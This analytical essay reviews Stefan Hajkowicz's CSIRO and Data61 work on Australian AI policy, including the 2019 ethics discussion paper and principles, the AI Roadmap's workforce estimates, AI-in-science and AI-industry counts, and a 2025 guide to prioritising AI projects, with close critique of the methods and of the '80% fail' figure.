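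In *The digital future of work in Australia*, Hajkowicz told InnovationAus, "This isn't a story about jobs disappearing." In *Tomorrow's Digitally Enabled Workforce*, CSIRO's video about the report, he said that technology would extinguish a lot of jobs and create a lot of new ones. The second statement is closer to the report.

Total employment has so far kept growing, from about 11.9 million people when the report came out to more than 14.5 million by late 2025, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics. Jobs can still be lost in the most exposed occupations while the total grows, but in August 2025 Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's labour market adviser, concluded that generative AI was more likely to change jobs than to replace them. The expected shift to freelancing has barely happened, and independent contractors still make up less than a tenth of the workforce.

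The British case study credits the report with more than 100 newspaper articles and with inspiring policies, but does not name any. It also notes that the report made no specific policy recommendations, which makes its influence hard to trace.

### The AI Ethics Framework

In the May 2018 budget the Australian government announced A$29.9 million for AI, along with plans for a national ethics framework and a technology roadmap. Data61 drafted both. Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues (2019) wrote the ethics discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, after workshops in Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne and Perth. The industry department released it on 5 April 2019 (Gradient Institute, 2019, *Our response to 'Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework'*) and took written submissions until 31 May.

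The paper bases its discussion on cases, including one from Houston, where a school district used proprietary software to assess teachers and fired some of them partly on its scores. The teachers' union went to court because nobody outside the company that made the software could see how it worked, and the district stopped using it when the case settled. Dawson and colleagues connect this case to fairness, transparency, contestability (a person's ability to challenge a decision) and accountability, which are four of their eight draft principles.

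The government consulted on the draft and published its own voluntary AI Ethics Principles in November 2019. Both documents have eight principles, but the two sets differ. The table pairs them by subject.

| Discussion paper, April 2019 | Government principles, November 2019 |
|---|---|
| Generates net benefits | Human, social and environmental wellbeing |
| Do no harm | Reliability and safety |
| Regulatory and legal compliance | None |
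| None | Human-centred values |
| Privacy protection | Privacy protection and security |
| Fairness | Fairness |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
| Contestability | Contestability |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The first change matters most. The draft required an AI system to produce benefits greater than its costs, which is the benefit-cost test that Hajkowicz had argued about with economists ten years earlier. The usual weakness of such tests is that a large gain for many people can outweigh serious harm to a few. The final version requires AI to benefit individuals, society and the environment but drops the comparison with costs, which makes the principle more humane but easier to satisfy.

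Dropping the legal compliance principle lost little, since companies must obey the law regardless of any voluntary principle. The new principle on human-centred values covers human rights, diversity and people's autonomy. The draft had discussed human rights at length but had no separate principle for them.

The draft also contains two versions of its principles. In the executive summary, people can challenge any algorithm that "impacts" them, and developers are accountable for its effects even if these are unintended. The chapter that sets out the framework omits the words about unintended effects and lets people challenge an algorithm only if it "significantly" impacts them, a condition the government kept. A company would therefore have needed an appeals process for a minor automated decision under the summary but not under the chapter.

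To put the principles into practice, Dawson and colleagues proposed nine tools:

- impact assessments
- internal or external reviews
- risk assessments
- best practice guidelines
- industry standards, training and possibly certification
- collaboration between industry and universities
- regular monitoring
- ways to appeal against a decision
- consultation

Most of these already existed for other technologies. The paper sensibly suggests choosing among them case by case, but leaves the choice to the organisation building or using the system.

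Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant on privacy and technology, objected to this kind of gap. In a message on The Mail Archive, Clarke wrote that many advocates and researchers were highly critical of the paper. Clarke said that it analysed threats and risks inadequately, that its principles were too narrow, and that it failed to face up to the need for regulation. Carolyn McKay, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, argued that the paper omitted a principle of legitimacy, which criminal justice needs because people comply with courts they regard as having moral authority. McKay added that a risk score can weaken that authority even if it is accurate. Gradient Institute, a research body concerned with ethical AI, welcomed the consultation.

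The discussion paper contains a partial answer to Clarke. Dawson and colleagues write that an ethics framework alone will not make AI safe, and that laws and standards are also needed. They also report that many of the people they consulted feared heavy regulation would push innovation offshore and favour large foreign companies over small Australian ones. Schleiger and Hajkowicz (2019), in *Artificial intelligence in Australia needs to get ethical*, presented ethics as a source of competitive advantage as well as a protection for rights. The final principles were somewhat broader than the draft, which partly met Clarke's second objection, but they remained voluntary, so his third objection still applied.

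In the paper, Dawson and colleagues dealt only with "narrow" AI, which performs a specific function, because they did not think AI comparable to human intelligence across many fields was likely by 2030. This quickly became a problem, as within four years millions of people were using a single system to write, program and answer medical questions. Advice to assess a system for its intended purpose is much harder to apply when the system has no particular purpose.

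Australian organisations now have more detailed guidance. Since October 2025, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* has set out six practices for firms. Federal agencies have a separate policy on responsible use, updated in December 2025.

### The AI Roadmap

The companion document came out in November 2019. Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, asked where a middle-sized country should concentrate its effort when, by their count, 14 governments and international bodies had already announced A$86 billion of AI programs. They recommended three areas:

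- health, ageing and disability
- cities, towns and infrastructure
- natural resources and the environment

They chose these as areas where Australia already has strengths, has a big problem to solve and could export the solution. In mining, for example, companies in the Pilbara region already run some of the world's most automated mines. The ore is getting poorer, with gold grades down from about 30 grams per tonne in the late 1800s to about 3, and new mines in Africa, Asia and South America will need similar technology.

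The criteria are reasonable. Choosing areas by them is a multiple criteria decision, and Hajkowicz had spent ten years telling public agencies how to make such decisions. But the Roadmap has no scores, weights or table of options. The team surveyed 72 AI start-ups and identified 285 uses of AI across the economy, but did not name any area it had considered and rejected. Finance, education and defence arguably meet the criteria, and a reader can't tell whether the team scored them poorly or didn't score them at all. The team called the analysis "early and emerging" and expected others to refine it.

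The case for specialising at all is also less settled than the Roadmap suggests. Hajkowicz and colleagues cite studies of European and OECD countries in which more specialised economies grew faster. They also describe the technology cluster around Cambridge, England, which grew to more than 1,200 companies by 2000 with almost no central direction. They acknowledge the tension and advise the government to specialise without getting in the way of lucky discoveries, which is sensible but hard to budget for.

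#### The estimate of AI specialists

The Roadmap projected that Australia would need between 32,000 and 161,000 AI specialists by 2030. The team started with more than 4 million job advertisements published since 2014, of which it classed 5,200 as closely related to AI. It combined these with other datasets to estimate that the number of AI specialists had grown from 650 in 2014 to 6,600 in 2019, then projected that number forward. The Roadmap does not give the formula or the growth rates, and attributes the wide range only to uncertainty about scientific progress and how quickly industry would adopt AI.

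An increase from 6,600 to 32,000 in eleven years works out to about 15% a year, and an increase to 161,000 works out to about 34%. The earlier increase from 650 to 6,600 was about 59% a year. Even the high estimate therefore implied a marked slowdown, which is reasonable given the small starting base.

The definition is a bigger problem. The 2030 figure includes people working in data science, yet the Roadmap states on the same page that Australia already had 301,000 data scientists in 2017. If all of them counted, the country had passed the upper estimate before the report came out. The team evidently meant a narrower group, but the Roadmap doesn't define it, and the estimate depends heavily on the definition. The "quick facts" at the front add to the confusion by giving only the upper figure and calling it the number of *new* workers, while the chapter it comes from describes the total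 workforce.

Some of the economic figures need similar care. The A$315 billion that appears several times is an estimate by Data61 and the consulting firm AlphaBeta for all digital technologies, including AI. Five AlphaBeta staff co-wrote the Roadmap. One chapter gives the figure as a value "by 2028" and another as a total for 2020 to 2030.

#### What the government did next

In June 2021 the government published an AI Action Plan, which included money for a National AI Centre inside CSIRO. Brookes reported in *‘No signs of a slowdown’* that by late 2022 a new Labor government had kept around A$113 million of AI funding but, after delays to earlier grants, had left open how to deliver it. The Roadmap may have helped make the case for spending, but it did not propose the centre. Hajkowicz and colleagues had suggested linking existing organisations in networks as an alternative to building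 new institutions.

### Who wrote them

Hajkowicz is the first of the Roadmap's twelve authors and its corresponding author. Six of the twelve worked at Data61, five at AlphaBeta and one for the Queensland government. CSIRO's *AI for health infrastructure and natural resources key to Australia's future prosperity* (2019) also calls him the lead author. The title pages show a more modest role than the one described by Great Expectation, a speakers' agency, which states that he "wrote Australia's national AI roadmap and ethics framework".

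On the ethics paper, Dawson and Schleiger are joint first authors and Hajkowicz is the last of eight, again as corresponding author. In many sciences the last place goes to the person who ran the group, and the Creative Innovation programme describes Hajkowicz as "Research Leader" on the combined project, which is probably the most accurate short description of his role. CSIRO's staff profile lists him as lead author of the Roadmap only, which matches the title pages. The word "framework" in the agency's sentence is also misleading, because the principles Australia adopted were the government's revision of the Data61 draft.

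### Counting AI in science

In 2022 Hajkowicz and CSIRO colleagues examined how widely scientists had adopted AI. They searched research publications from 1960 to 2021 and found AI in 98% of fields, with the fastest growth in the final five years. Brookes reported that AI use was among the heaviest in mathematics, decision sciences, engineering, neuroscience and the health professions.

Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues explained their method in the version they published in the journal *Technology in Society* in 2023. They took 137 million peer-reviewed publications from a database called The Lens, sorted them into 333 fields, and counted a publication as AI-related if it contained any of 214 phrases that OECD expert groups had drawn up. About 3.1 million publications contained at least one. AI appeared in 14% of fields in 1960, in more than half by 1972 and in more than 80% by 1986.

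The 98% figure measures how widely AI has spread across fields, not how much scientists use it. Only about 2.3% of publications over the whole period were AI-related (3.1 million out of 137 million). The threshold was clearly low, since four fifths of fields had already met it by 1986, when few scientists outside computing used AI routinely.

Searching for phrases also produces errors. A neuroscientist who writes about a "neural network" may mean living cells, which may inflate neuroscience's high ranking. A law article on whether courts should use machine learning matches the search even though its author used no AI. Fashions in terminology also affect the results, because some of what researchers now call machine learning is statistics that they would have called something else in 1995.

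The search can also miss research that uses AI. A biologist may use software that contains a trained model but mention only the software's name, and a list of phrases that experts drew up one year will miss terms that scientists coin the next.

The researchers did not expect another "AI winter" like those that had followed two earlier booms, and they have been right. They were more cautious about whether AI made science more productive, which they still called "a promise". Counting publications could not have settled that question, because a paper can show that scientists used AI without showing whether they learned anything faster. Publication counts have also become a poorer measure of AI use since 2022, because researchers who have a language model write their analysis code often have no reason to mention it in the paper.

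## National AI Centre reports and the current role, 2023 to 2026

Hajkowicz and colleagues also searched for AI phrases to measure Australia's own AI industry, in a series of reports with the National AI Centre. Two came out in 2023, and the one subtitled "Catalysing an AI industry" covered companies whose core product was AI. *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Bratanova, Hajkowicz and colleagues, 2025) widened the study to include companies that use AI. Bratanova and Hajkowicz are its joint first authors.

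### Counting companies

The team searched business databases and the annual reports of listed companies for 337 phrases, up from 105 in 2023. A company qualified if it was headquartered in Australia and publicly said it developed AI or built it into its products or operations. The team found 1,533 companies, 1,121 private and 412 public. About 85% of the private companies had 50 or fewer staff.

Bratanova and colleagues call this a sample, not a full count. Some companies advertise AI that they barely use to attract investors, and others keep quiet about AI that they rely on. Including companies that only use AI also stretches the term "AI company". The team defines AI companies as those whose main products and skills concern AI, yet its success stories include Flight Centre, a travel agency with a chatbot. Counting every business that uses AI would make the total far higher, since a survey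 the team cites found that 37% of small and medium-sized businesses had adopted it.

The team warns against comparing the total with 2023's, because the method changed, but later treats the "sharp increase" as a sign of a fast-changing industry. Founding dates are a better guide and suggest steadier growth. The sample contains 639 private companies founded in the 2010s, about 64 a year, and 110 founded in 2023 and 2024, or 55 a year. Young companies take time to appear in databases, so the recent figure is probably too low, but these data don't show the "surge" the team describes.

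### Jobs, papers and patents

The team measured demand for workers by counting online job advertisements, collected by the analytics firm Lightcast, that mentioned at least one AI phrase. It took publications and patents from The Lens, the database used in the earlier study of AI in science, and counted a patent as Australian if at least one inventor lived in Australia.

| Measure | 2015 | 2024 |
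|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements asking for AI skills | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Organisations advertising for AI skills | 483 (2.7%) | 1,532 (3.8%) |
| AI share of Australian publications | 5.3% | 11.6% |
| Australian share of the world's AI publications | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Australian AI patents | 170 | 629 |
| Australian share of the world's AI patents | 0.22% | 0.18% |

The number of organisations seeking AI skills more than tripled, but the data also covered more than twice as many hiring organisations by 2024, so the share seeking AI skills rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Some of the jobs are surprising, such as glaziers, who appear because they recalibrate driver-assistance systems after repairing windscreens. Nearly a third of the 2024 advertisements for authors and editors asked for AI skills, mainly because companies wanted people to help train generative models.

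Job advertisements show how many people employers want to hire, not how many they employ, so they can't be used to test the AI Roadmap's projection for 2030.

The publication counts have a different problem. The most common phrase was "logistic regression", a statistical method that medical researchers used long before the AI boom. It appears in 15,854 of the 93,302 AI-related publications, or 17%. The team acknowledges that the method may not count as AI but kept it because a Stanford University list includes it. This may help explain the odd finding that Australian AI research specialises most in veterinary science, with dentistry also near the top, since researchers in both fields use logistic regression to study what makes disease more likely. The veterinary result also rests on only about 300 papers in ten years.

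Over the decade, Australia produced nearly 23 AI publications for every AI patent. The team's worldwide totals for 2024 work out to about 1.9 publications per patent. Bratanova and colleagues see the gap as a failure to turn research into products. They may be right, but patents are a weak measure of commercial success in software, where many companies rely on secrecy or speed instead.

### A return to geography

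Hajkowicz had studied clusters of technology companies in Australia in 2023, and the 2025 report covers clusters of AI companies. The team found addresses for 1,262 companies. One language model picked each company's likely headquarters, a second checked the choice, and people tested the results. The team then ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points packed more closely than those in the surrounding area and leaves isolated points ungrouped. It found 25 clusters containing 858 companies, or 68% of those with an address.

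Bratanova and colleagues name central Melbourne as the largest cluster, with 188 companies. But the algorithm split Sydney into twelve clusters and Melbourne into only four, and Sydney's clusters contain more companies in total, 292 to Melbourne's 254. The ranking also compares areas of very different sizes. Companies in the "Adelaide CBD" cluster are on average 16 kilometres from its centre, while those in one central Sydney cluster are about 30 metres from theirs.

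The evidence on specialisation, which the team measured with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, is more useful. The index squares each industry's percentage share of a cluster and adds the results, so a cluster spread evenly over ten industries would score 1,000 and one with a single industry 10,000. Brisbane scores 730, while West Perth scores 2,493 because 17 of its 29 companies work in energy, raw materials and utilities. This fits the Roadmap's argument that Australian AI would grow out of existing strengths such as mining.

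The map doesn't show that AI companies cluster more than others do. Office-based firms of all kinds gather in city centres, and the team did not compare AI companies with them. A headquarters may also be far from the work, as when a company in Perth automates a mine in the Pilbara.

### Foundation models and sovereign capability

A separate report in the Centre's programme dealt with foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models that companies adapt for particular tasks. In the 2025 report, Bratanova and colleagues name three Australian examples, all specialised: Leonardo.Ai's Phoenix for making images, Sapia.ai's SAIGE for job interviews, and Harrison.ai's model for reading X-rays. They conclude that Australia's advantage lies in applying AI to its established industries rather than competing with the global giants.

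All the team's interviewees thought Australia could not rely on foreign-made products to solve its largest problems, and they called for "sovereign" technology under Australian control. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team chose only 15 people to interview, and six of the 13 it thanks by name are university professors, whose institutions would benefit from more research funding. But the concern is reasonable, because a hospital that builds its systems on a foreign model depends on the supplier's prices and another country's laws. The team lists sovereignty among the things it does not know enough about, and doesn't estimate what an Australian alternative would cost.

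### A guide to choosing AI projects

In the same month, Hajkowicz (2025) returned to the subject of his early environmental work with *Evaluating and prioritising artificial intelligence projects*. The 14-page guide opens with a checklist of 26 questions under nine headings, including data, risk and ethics, and governance. A "no" or "unsure" marks a point that may need more analysis. One of the best questions is whether a simpler solution without AI would work as well.

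Hajkowicz then sets out ways to value a project. They include the four methods that Hajkowicz compared for environmental decisions in 2006: benefit-cost analysis, cost effectiveness analysis, cost utility analysis and MCA. The guide also covers standard financial measures, such as net present value (future income minus costs, with later amounts counting for less), and real options analysis, which values the freedom to change plans.

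An invented example shows why that freedom matters. A project costs A$10 million and has a 20% chance of earning A$40 million, so on average it loses A$2 million (0.2 × 40 − 10 = −2). Suppose instead that the first A$1 million pays for a pilot that shows whether the project will work, and the company spends the other A$9 million only if the pilot succeeds. The project then gains A$5.2 million on average (0.2 × (40 − 9) − 1 = 5.2). Real pilots are less conclusive, but even an imperfect one can make a project worth starting when committing all the money at once would lose money on average.

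MCA then combines the separate assessments. This is the water managers' method with new criteria, such as net present value, social benefit, technical feasibility, ethical risk and fit with strategy. Decision makers and others affected usually agree on the weights through discussion. The last step is to change the weights and scores to see whether the ranking holds, which partly addresses the economists' objection that the weights are arbitrary.

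However, the guide leaves out the 2008 procedure's step of converting scores to a common scale. If one project has a net present value of A$2 million and scores 3 out of 10 on ethics, while another has A$1.9 million and scores 9, a manager who simply adds the weighted numbers will favour the first project because the dollar figures are so much larger than the ethics scores. The criteria can also overlap. If the estimate of net present value already allows for the chance of technical failure, adding a separate feasibility score penalises the project twice for the same risk.

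When projects are scored, high profits can still make up for serious ethical risk, just as a dam's yield could make up for a ruined wetland. Hajkowicz wants organisations to plan how they will reduce ethical risks before development starts, which helps, but he doesn't suggest a minimum ethical standard that every project must meet before it is scored.

The guide also recommends managing AI projects as a portfolio, so that one failure doesn't end the whole program. This is sound advice, but the guide omits the knapsack calculation that MCAT used to find the best affordable set of projects. It also has no worked example of scoring and no evidence that organisations using these methods have fewer failures. It is a competent introduction, but a manager who wants to carry out the analysis would do better with the 2008 paper.

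### Where the 80% comes from

Hajkowicz justifies the guide by claiming that 80% or more of AI projects fail. He cites a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, and *Why Data Science Projects Fail*, a 2024 book by Douglas Gray and Evan Shellshear.

Hajkowicz accurately writes that RAND "cites estimates" of the failure rate, since RAND did not measure it. According to *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026), RAND's researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers and identified five root causes of failure. Such interviews can explain failures but can't show how common they are.

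The estimates may come from a *Fortune* newsletter, though this is unconfirmed. In *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, Kahn (2022) wrote that recent surveys of business leaders put the failure rate between 83% and 92%. Kahn did not name the surveys, and cited them while introducing the founder of a company that sells AI software and promises results within 30 days.

The book is not a stronger source for the number. In UQ Business School's *Question the hype*, Shellshear states that 80% of AI projects fail. Shellshear and Gray drew on academic literature, blog posts and podcasts, but the article gives no calculation. According to Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, a similar figure of 85% may come from a misreading of a 2018 prediction by the research firm Gartner, which was about projects that would produce erroneous results because of bias.

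The meaning of the 80% figure then changed as CSIRO used it to promote the guide in a news release (CSIRO, 2025), on its web page *How to choose and invest in the right AI projects*, and in a webinar notice from its alumni network.

| Source | Share that fails | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Hajkowicz, guide | 80% or more | Missing the project's goals or never going into use |
| Bratanova and colleagues | 80% | Not getting past the pilot stage |
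| UQ Business School | 80% | Ending before a meaningful launch |
| CSIRO, news release | Up to 80% | Not defined |
| CSIRO, web page | 80% | Not defined |
| CSIRO, webinar notice | Up to 80% | Not delivering value, because of the wrong choice of use |

"80% or more" and "up to 80%" can both be true only if the figure is exactly 80%. A forum of the Royal Society of New South Wales later attributed the number to CSIRO, which had not measured it.

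Counting every abandoned pilot as a failure also contradicts the guide's advice. In the invented example, stopping after a bad pilot saves A$9 million. Shellshear similarly says that failure in AI is "not always a bad thing".

Hajkowicz's explanation, that organisations mostly fail by choosing the wrong projects, has better support. In RAND's study, 84% of the interviewees from industry named leadership as the main cause of failure, although engineers may be inclined to blame managers. Shellshear and Gray found that projects failed mainly because nobody had established that the organisation needed them and because the data were poor. Careful selection would help with the first problem and sometimes with the second.

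Many AI projects do fail, but nobody in this chain of sources has shown that the share is 80%. Bratanova and colleagues, who repeat the figure, also write that there is little evidence on the returns Australian firms get from AI projects. The guide's advice would be just as sensible if 40% of projects failed.

Another figure in the guide is wrong. Hajkowicz puts private AI investment in the United States in 2024 at A$101.99 billion, citing Stanford's AI Index, but Bratanova and colleagues, using the same index, give A$166.4 billion, which matches Stanford's original figure of US$109.1 billion.

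### Views on AI since 2023

Hajkowicz's recent advice is to invest in AI, but selectively. In the July 2025 news release, he said that many organisations were "investing in the wrong projects". According to the guide, doing nothing could be riskier than investing. It also advises public agencies to count lost jobs and retraining among a project's possible costs, which is more practical than the broad employment forecasts of 2016.

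On regulation, Bratanova and colleagues report that the industry increasingly wants "guardrails" and clearer guidance. They cite a survey in which 78% of organisations believed their AI systems followed ethical principles, but only 29% had adopted the practices needed to ensure they did. That gap supports critics of the voluntary approach Australia took in 2019.

Hajkowicz's expectations of AI have risen sharply. In 2015 he saw no feasible path to robots overtaking humans. Ten years later, he and his co-authors thought it plausible that models would reason beyond human comprehension within a few years. The guide calls the benefits of greater machine intelligence "practically boundless". The risks it covers include bias, privacy, job losses and misuse, but neither publication discusses people losing control of AI or a catastrophe caused by it. An investment guide or an industry survey is unlikely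 to cover that subject, so the omission is not evidence of Hajkowicz's views on it.

### The current position

The guide gives Hajkowicz's title as Chief Research Consultant in Analytics and Decision Sciences at CSIRO, while the news release places the same job at Data61. In May 2026 CSIRO's staff profile still used that title and described him as working with large Australian companies and organisations on AI strategy. It listed his fields as AI, management science and economic geography.

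The same profile dates his time at CSIRO "1999-2025". The biography describes the work in the present tense, so 2025 is probably the year the page was last updated rather than the year he left. The profile is not enough to confirm that he still held the post in December 2026.
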